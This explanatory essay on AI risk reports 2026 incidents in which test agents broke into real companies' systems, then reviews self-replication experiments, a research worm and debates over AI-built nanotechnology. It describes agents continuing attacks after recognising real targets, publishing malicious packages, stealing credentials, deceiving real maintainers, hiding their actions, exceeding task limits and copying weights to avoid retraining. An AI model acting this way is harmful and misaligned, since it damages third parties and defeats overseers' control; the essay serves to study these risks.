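Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started reviewing its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs broke into the same organisation, so Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

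All the runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. Claude could therefore reach real systems without escaping from anything, and it got into them with basic techniques such as trying weak passwords.

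The incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, was looking for a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's website. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but did not stop the attack. In two of those runs, it went on to argue that the real company must be part of the exercise.

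Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Early in the run, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

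The third model, an internal research model and the newest of the three, couldn't find its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic considers it possible that these incidents show steady improvement from one model to the next, but warns that they were isolated and not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and came across different evidence, and the third had already broken in before it stopped. Anthropic also regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair where Claude believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which worked out that the system was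 real and carried on.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had noticed the break-ins, which might never have been discovered without the review.

### Money for a phone number

One episode in the Mythos 5 run is a small, clear example of an instrumental goal. Claude needed a PyPI account to publish its software, an email address to get the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that would accept it and went ahead with the rest of the plan.

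Nobody had told Claude to raise money, and the exercise was not about money. Money became useful only as a means, four steps away from the goal. Claude also stopped pursuing money as soon as it found another way to get an email address, which a system that pursued money for its own sake would have had no reason to do.

The amount of money was tiny, and Claude may have thought it was simulated like everything else. But Anthropic judged that the lengths Claude went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

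### Other companies, same testing partner

Several tests that Irregular ran for other developers went wrong in a similar way. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that a wrong setting at Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a cybersecurity test, Reuters (2026) reported. Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to a statement quoted by Shepparton News. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta did not name the third party or identify the systems the model had reached, so it's hard to say what the model gained.

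Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May. It guessed passwords to get into one and used publicly exposed credentials to get into the other two. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. According to Kerns in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), it retrieved no information. If this account is right, Gemini reacted as Anthropic had hoped Claude would.

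Google had known about the break-ins since July but confirmed them only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It said it hadn't considered them serious enough to announce. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had until then been one of the few large AI developers with no such lapse on record. The absence of a public report is therefore weak evidence that a developer's models have not broken into computers.

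### When the testers left the internet on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents the task of breaking into a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, because it wanted to see what the agents could do with the resources a human attacker would have. It had not told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

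AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The 21% figure is less reliable than it looks. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the runs may not all reflect independent decisions to break the rules.

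In the most serious run, the agent came across a public software project unrelated to the test and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It tried to get malicious code into the project, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent messages to the project's real maintainers. One maintainer rejected the code. Someone else, who suspected it was malicious, ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did. This briefly gave the agent access to that environment, which was a small but real gain of access to someone else's computer. AISI found no evidence of harm, but added that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

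AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed to watch the test itself might have caught the agent sooner, but AISI had none. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI's technical report called the Mythos 5 run the clearest example the institute had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI couldn't establish whether or when the agent understood that the people were real.

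In both the AISI and OpenAI cases, some agents also tried to disguise what they had done.

In a milder case from a different test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a sandbox that AISI had developed and reached information beyond the test. The US research firm Frontier Security was testing the model's skill at defending computers. The firm, not Moonshot, reported the escape, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The model exploited a network misconfiguration in the sandbox software, RANE (2026) reported. It did not go on to hack anyone else's website or service, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

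### Break-ins on ordinary tasks

A model that attacks the wrong company during a hacking exercise can do real damage, but the mistake is weak evidence of how likely the model is to break into computers unasked. Agents whose tasks didn't involve hacking provide better evidence of that.

There are fewer such cases, and less is known about them. In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that it had been working on a health research task. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

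Willison lists several more incidents. Agents on a web research task spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, using them as a message board much like the one inside OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, hundreds of thousands of data queries, and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Most of this is closer to unauthorized use than to breaking in and stealing. But together with the spreadsheet and protein tasks in May, it shows that agents sometimes exceed their limits when nobody has asked them to hack anything.

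### How closely do the cases fit?

None of the cases closely matches the prediction that a system would break into computers to get more computing power for its task. One reason may be that these agents didn't lack computing power. More processors directly help an agent calculate digits of pi, but to fill in a spreadsheet from files it can't open, it needs something else, such as an internet connection. The agents sought what they needed to finish their tasks, whether that was a protein file, a phone number or information about a scorer. This fits the broader argument about instrumental goals quite well, apart from the ROME case, where the link to a task is missing. The cases provide little evidence about how agents would behave on a task that more processors would help with.

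The broader argument also suggests that agents are most likely to take risks when they are struggling. The OpenAI case is consistent with this, since nearly all the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved.

| Case | Resource gained | Was hacking part of the assigned task? | Was the sandbox sealed? | Fit with "hacking to gain computing power" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
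| ROME | Processors for mining, and an outside connection | No | Meant to be, but the agent got a connection out | Partial: it misused processors already assigned to its training |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internet access, credentials, private data and code, control of servers | Yes, but only against one program inside the test | Meant to be, but agents broke out | Partial: it gained control of machines, but mainly wanted information about the scorer |
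| OpenAI and Medicare | Non-public files | No, the task was health research | No, the agent reached the live web | Weak: it gained data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and several hundred rows of data | Yes, against a fictional company | No, by mistake | Weak: it gained access and data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials and further access, but no money | Yes, against a fictional company | No, by mistake | Weak, although it also sought money |
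| Anthropic's research model | Access to one company's application | Yes, against a fictional company | No, by mistake | Weak: it gained access, then stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Access to three companies' systems | Yes, in a hacking exercise | No, by mistake | Weak: it gained access, then stopped |
| Meta's model | Access through a flaw in another company's service | Yes, in a cybersecurity test | No, by mistake | Unclear: Meta hasn't described what the model reached |
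| AISI's tests | Brief access to a stranger's isolated environment | Yes, against a simulated network | No, AISI allowed internet access | Weak: the agent wanted to solve the challenge |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Information outside the test | No, the test was of defensive skills | Meant to be, but a wrong setting left a gap | Weak: it left the sandbox but hacked no third party |

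## Can an AI system copy itself onto other computers?

AI systems have done this in tests. In experiments published in 2026, AI agents broke into machines and set up working copies of a model there, and some copies then did the same to other machines. The researchers had told the agents to do this and had given the machines weak security. There is much less evidence that copies could survive once someone tried to remove them, or that current models would start copying themselves without being told to.

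### Why copies matter

When an AI agent takes over a computer, the model itself usually still runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can end the break-in by switching the model off. *Self-replication* is when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. Shutting down one machine would then not be enough to stop it. Researchers raise this concern in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

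Copies also change the earlier worked example, in which stealing computing power is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If a copy elsewhere can carry on with the same chance of finishing the task, the system loses nothing by getting caught, so the theft is worth attempting however high the risk.

Lasting replication would need four things:

- the model's files, mainly its *weights*, which are the numbers that training produced
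- suitable hardware, usually graphics processors with a lot of memory
- money to rent that hardware, or stolen access to someone else's
- survival after discovery, when people start looking for copies and removing them

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights. The weights of Claude and GPT models are on their developers' servers, so an agent would have to steal them before it could copy one of those models.

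### From one machine to the next

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, a US research group. The researchers told an agent to break into a particular machine and install a complete, working copy of a model and its agent program. The machine had the processors and disk space that the model needed, and it ran a web application that the researchers had built with one simple flaw and no defences. The application contained login details for the machine. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

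| Model doing the hacking | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

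Only the Qwen models, open-weight models from Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can hack a machine and set up a different model there. In some runs, the agent worked out on its own that it could download the weights from Hugging Face.

Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later, so the improvement was fast. The newest models in these tests are older than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the 2026 break-ins, so the figures are probably too low for current systems.

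In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine in India. Each machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it there. One demonstration doesn't give a success rate. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals.

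The prompt told the agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding servers with both a usable flaw and the right processors would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

### A worm on a test network

A *worm* is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so fixing those flaws was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine.

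The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness. In 15 week-long runs, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself onto 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In at least one run, it reached seven generations of copies.

The researchers gave the worm a library of hacking guidance. They also gave it ready-made tools for installing copies, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do the installation itself. Most copies didn't include the model, because only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having suitable processors. Copies on the other machines sent their requests to a model running elsewhere, which the researchers provided from a shared pool of processors in the main runs. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing the model too in 22 of 32 attempts.

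More than half of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine failed, often because it found the right weakness but wrote faulty code. It still spread because the copies kept trying. A low success rate is therefore weak protection if the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

The worm also changed its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. Guan and colleagues expected that they couldn't rely on any safeguard inside the infected machines, so they kept the controls that contained the worm on the underlying host computers, where it couldn't reach them.

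### The Fudan studies and RepliBench

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced self-replication more than a year earlier, in tests that required no hacking. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two systems to replicate themselves on the computer they were already running on. Each system started in a folder that contained all its files. The system using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model in response to a suspected conflict between programs.

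The same group then tested 32 systems, ten times each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 succeeded at least once and that the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The paper gives its success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another. This time the copy had to run in a separate *container*, which works like a small virtual computer. The researchers supplied the container and its login details, and the system again had its own files.

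One objection is that copying files you already have onto a machine you're allowed to use is easy. Pan and colleagues reply that the task was more than copying and pasting, because the copy had to run and respond to new instructions. They had also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the system had to notice what was missing and install it. The reply is fair in that the systems completed a fiddly installation without help. But the hard parts of escaping from a developer would be getting the weights out and finding somewhere to run them, and the researchers had provided both the weights and a machine. In the Palisade tests, the agents had to break into the new machine, but the weights were still available on the old one.

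*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks the problem into 20 groups of tasks. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing copies, and keeping them running. One task requires an agent to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

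These tasks are simplified, and the agent attempts them separately. A real escape would require completing every stage in sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid being noticed.

### Would a system copy itself unasked?

The success rates above measure capability, because researchers had instructed the agents to replicate or to do part of the job. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the propensity of 21 models to replicate, using instructions that didn't mention copying. Each agent ran as part of an online service on a group of machines and could start more copies of that service, including itself.

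In one task, requests were piling up and the agent had to get the service back to normal. Starting copies was a sensible solution, so the researchers counted only the trials in which an agent started more than the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B did this in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. In another task, an automatic process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. A model's behaviour on one task was a poor guide to its behaviour on the other.

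According to the paper, over half of the models have "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" under pressure. This seems too strong, because the agents were using ordinary controls on machines the researchers had given them to manage, and in the second task they were told to keep the service running. On the first task, Qwen2.5-72B started 66 copies over its ten trials while Claude Sonnet 4 managed with 20, which makes Qwen's behavior wasteful but not an escape.

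The paper also concludes that the threat of shutdown can lead agents to ignore rules. When the researchers told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, it started copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, the number rose to three, a difference that could easily be chance.

Stronger evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves comes from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. So a model may try to copy itself if it has a particular reason to, but the researchers had to create that reason.

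By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. Anthropic reported that Claude did not copy itself to an outside computer in any of the three 2026 incidents. Those incidents covered only six runs, and Claude's task, finding a hidden piece of data, didn't require a copy of itself. An agent would have more reason to make copies on a project lasting months, because someone might switch it off before it finished.

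### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR described a threat it called *rogue replication*, in which AI agents run on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues say this could produce a growing population of agents that nobody owns, with no single off switch.

Such a population would grow if each copy made more than one new copy before someone removed it. The Palisade results allow a very rough estimate of whether that would happen. On the third target, Qwen3.5-122B produced 6 working copies in 421 runs, counting those in which it refused, so a copy would need about 70 attempts to make one new copy. If an attempt takes an hour, that is about three days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, so the population would grow under these assumptions. But the estimate also assumes that the copies keep finding machines as easy to break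 into as Palisade's, and only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable processors.

Later evidence suggests that some of the requirements are easier to meet than they seemed. An agent can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one, and Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour. A rogue agent based on a more powerful model could also install a weaker one to continue its work, as Opus 4.6 did with Qwen.

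Survival still looks like the hardest requirement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such groups to become substantially more robust within months.

AI companies' safety policies now give replication less weight, even though models have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a capability that required stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

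One possible justification comes from a commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a LessWrong essay. The commenter argues that researchers first proposed replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracked, and that people later mistook it for a danger in its own right. Another commenter thought the essay wasn't alarming enough, because AI systems would be able to replicate with human help before they could do it alone.

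Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. The 2026 tests support this view, since the agents replicated because people told them to. A criminal could give the same instruction, and if the agent ran an open-weight model on stolen processors, no AI company could cut off its access.

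## Could an AI build physical infrastructure through biology?

No AI system is known to have built physical infrastructure through biology. The argument that a far more capable system could do so relies on the fact that living cells already turn sunlight, air and water into copies of themselves. Critics mostly accept this but doubt that a designer, however clever, could quickly turn cells into something that builds and maintains machines.

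### What software still needs from people

An AI that had copied itself onto a thousand stolen servers would still depend on people to run the power stations, replace failed parts and make the chips. If those people all stopped working, the copies would stop too once the backup generators ran out of fuel. So an AI with any long project has a reason to seek electricity and machines that don't need people. This dependence also protects us, because an AI that wiped out the people who run the electricity grid would lose the electricity it runs on. Anyone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity therefore has to explain what would do those people's work.

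Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, discussed "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His main candidate was *molecular nanotechnology*, hypothetical machines the size of molecules that build things by putting atoms in chosen places. He described a scenario, which he acknowledged inventing, in which a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person gets from predicting the shapes of proteins to working nanotechnology in about a week, the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thought.

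He is more confident in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work people do.) In the version MIRI hosts, he writes that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, people make and combine the AI's first biological parts without knowing what they are for. The parts form a tiny factory, which builds better machines that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air. These final machines would be about as strong as diamond, and he calls them "diamondoid bacteria", though they would not be bacteria. He offers this as a lower bound because he thinks a smarter planner would probably find something better.

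### Cells as a first factory

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most detailed version of the argument is in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*.

The argument starts with algae. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and many kinds can double their numbers in less than a day. Its *ribosomes* are molecular machines that read a genetic instruction and string together small molecules called amino acids in the order it specifies. The chain then folds into a protein. A porcupine and a bacterium have essentially the same ribosomes, and the differences between them come from their instructions. Proteins can also assemble other materials, which is how bodies make bone and trees make wood. So anyone who could write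 the right instructions would already have a general-purpose builder that copies itself.

The supplement then argues that a good engineer could improve on what cells make. Evolution works by small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful on their own, so it can't go back and fix a bad layout. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart, and runs back up, a total of about fifteen feet. Evolution also favoured weak materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, which makes proteins easy to modify by chance but poor for building. An engineer, who doesn't need to rely on chance, could use ribosomes to make simple tools, then use those tools to make stronger ones that no ribosome could produce directly.

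Algae prove that a self-copying, solar-powered machine is possible. It's less clear that engineers could get from algae to much more useful machines. The supplement points out that aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much cargo as the strongest birds, which is a fair example of engineers beating evolution. Engineers have also built machines that are stronger and faster than living things, but none that come close to them at self-replication, which is the ability the scenario needs most.

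Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to their book, and the book's takeover story leaves it out.

### Twenty doublings

Self-replication matters because repeated doubling is fast. One gram of something that doubles 20 times becomes 1,048,576 grams, or slightly more than a tonne. This takes 20 days at one doubling a day, or 20 years at one doubling a year.

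| What is doubling | Time to double | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical molecular factories, on a cautious estimate | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| The fastest strain of algae that the supplement mentions | Just over 2 hours | Just under 2 days |
| Many ordinary algae | 10 to 20 hours | 8 to 17 days |
| A fully automated economy using present-day methods | About 1 year | About 20 years |

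The automated economy in the last row would start from the world's existing steelworks, mines and chip factories, not from one gram. Three doublings of those industries would matter far more than 20 doublings of a gram of algae.

Doubling also stops when resources run out. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* points out that bacteria are machines that copy themselves molecule by molecule, and that they took over the world billions of years ago. They haven't converted the whole planet into more bacteria because food, space and other organisms limit their growth.

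Energy is one limit we can estimate. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), many single-celled organisms produce about 0.0001 grams of new cells per joule when energy limits their growth. At that rate, a tonne of cells takes ten billion joules, or about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity a British home uses in a year. The last of the 20 doublings adds half a tonne, so it needs half that energy in one day, an average of 58 kilowatts.

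If algae turned 3% of sunlight into growth, and sunlight averaged 200 watts per square metre, they would need about a hectare of water to do this. Real ponds are less efficient, but a few hectares are easy to find. Another 20 daily doublings would bring the total to about a million tonnes, which would need at least a million hectares, an area about the size of Lebanon. By then the algae would no longer be doubling every day, and people would have noticed them.

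Much of the energy ends up as heat. A wide pond loses this heat easily, but a compact tank would need cooling, because 58 kilowatts is about what twenty electric kettles give off.

Materials are another limit. The essay *grey goo is unlikely*, named after the old idea of tiny machines that consume everything, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could get its materials from the air anywhere, but one that also needed a rare metal could multiply only where somebody supplied it.

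There may also be limits on speed. A cell has to copy its genes and build a new set of bulky ribosomes before it can divide. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* suggests that biologists could speed up division by simplifying both. But in a 2025 study, Tommaso Cossetto, Jonathan Rodenfels and Pablo Sartori found what they consider fundamental energy limits on how cells can grow. They don't yet know the molecular reasons for these limits, according to *Cracking organisms' energy code*, a summary from MPI-CBG, the German institute behind the work.

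A further problem is that a redesigned alga can't use the same energy both to deposit material for an AI's machines and to copy itself. Suppose the working algae double every 24 hours, and mutants that no longer deposit material double every 20. After 100 days the working algae have doubled 100 times and the mutants 120 times, so the ratio of mutants to working algae has grown about a millionfold. A designer could delay this by making mutations rarer or by regularly starting again from fresh stock, but selection would still favour the algae that copy themselves fastest, which are rarely the most useful ones.

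### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The plan also requires the cells, or something they make, to build machines out of materials stronger than protein. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out how this might be done in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed *mechanosynthesis*, in which a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it onto the exact spot where it should bond. Ordinary chemistry relies on mixed molecules colliding by chance. The supplement compares that to making a Lego model by shaking a bag of bricks, while mechanosynthesis would be like placing each brick by hand.

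Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that no such hand could work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and that the fingers needed to control them all wouldn't fit because they too would be made of atoms. He also thought that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. In an exchange published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind, and that ribosomes build precise structures without them. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and with a limited range of materials, so a factory based on them could not make things like steel or silicon chips.

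Drexler and Smalley each had a point. *grey goo is unlikely* mentions the complaint, common among Drexler's defenders, that Smalley made up an unworkable method and then refuted it. Ribosomes do show that molecules can build other molecules precisely. But Smalley's last answer is the one that matters for an AI that wants its own infrastructure. Such an AI already has plenty of ways to obtain protein but can't easily get chips, and neither ribosomes nor any machine derived from them has ever made a chip.

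### Ten months on a diamond surface

A few scientists tried to put Drexler's idea into practice, as a computational physicist who writes as titotal recounts in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build a "nanofactory" that could make almost anything, including another nanofactory. They chose diamond-like materials for their strength. They expected to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

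Almost all of their work was theoretical. One of their papers simulated a very simple task, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaves them there. We can pick up a brick and let go of it because friction holds it in our grip. A single atom has to form a chemical bond with the tool, and that bond then has to break at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then tearing your hand away.

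In the simulations, the atoms bonded to the surface. But when the tool pulled back, taking the carbon with it required less energy than leaving it in place. One version of the tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four attempts out of five, and another failed every time. Tools could also fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory with billions of them. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the better tool worked every time. titotal finds that hard to believe, but says he doesn't know enough about the method to judge it.

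Only one team, led by the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, did experiments. Moriarty was a critic of the idea before he joined the project, which he did after a debate about it. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. Without good images, they couldn't have known whether an atom was in the right place. They then moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

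titotal guesses that at the present rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. He also recalls that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that two or three private companies are still pursuing the research, so the field may not be quite as dead as it looks.

This history is strong evidence against diamond in particular, but a failed project with one experimental team is weak evidence about materials in general. titotal agrees. He gives a diamond-like nanofactory a 0 to 10% chance of being possible even in principle, but he is over 95% confident that *some* self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria is possible. He finds DNA-based nanotechnology more promising because evolution has already produced much of what it needs.

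### Can thinking replace experiments?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that titotal had answered the wrong question. Few people now expect ordinary human science to reach nanofactories soon, and Kokotajlo wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory and a 5% chance of one based on diamond. He admitted that he had more or less made these numbers up, but said titotal's were no better.

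Most of the disagreement is about experiments. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that his scenario requires an AI to design everything correctly from existing data, without the trial and error that human inventors need. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. They accept that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes because the hour in the shop is unchanged.

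But they think a clever enough mind can shorten the physical testing too. It can find the answer in existing data, run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable one, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years using better methods and equipment. They also point to Einstein, whose theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse test, which came years later.

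The genome example is better than the Einstein one. Mercury's orbit depends mainly on gravity and a few large objects, and astronomers had been measuring it for centuries. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another, many of them in ways nobody has measured, and reasoning alone cannot supply those measurements. The genome project sped up enormously because people built better machines, but it still took 13 years.

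Protein folding is the best test so far. AlphaFold 2, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins very well. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do this without a computer the size of a planet, and MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin* notes, with some sarcasm, that people ask this less often since AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky was right about that. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about half a century, and there are no such data for machines that have never existed.

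If a design needs 100 tests in a row and each takes a week because cells need time to grow, the project takes nearly two years, however fast the AI thinks. If better thinking cuts the number of tests to ten, the project takes ten weeks. Nobody knows how many tests a design would really need, and people on both sides seem to base most of their confidence on a guess.

### Who does the laboratory work?

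Tests also require physical work. The supplement's page on instrumental convergence describes an AI that hires people for small, innocent-looking jobs, none of whom knows about the others, until it controls a whole supply chain. titotal argues that an AI relying on people in laboratories can work only as fast as they do. Without them, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years.

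Kokotajlo doubted both parts of this argument. He said that people who only carry out instructions don't slow down the thinking, and that a million superintelligences with a cooperative country behind them might have an automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal asked whether someone in that country would tip off the rest of the world. Kokotajlo hadn't assumed secrecy, but he accepted that secret work would be much harder.

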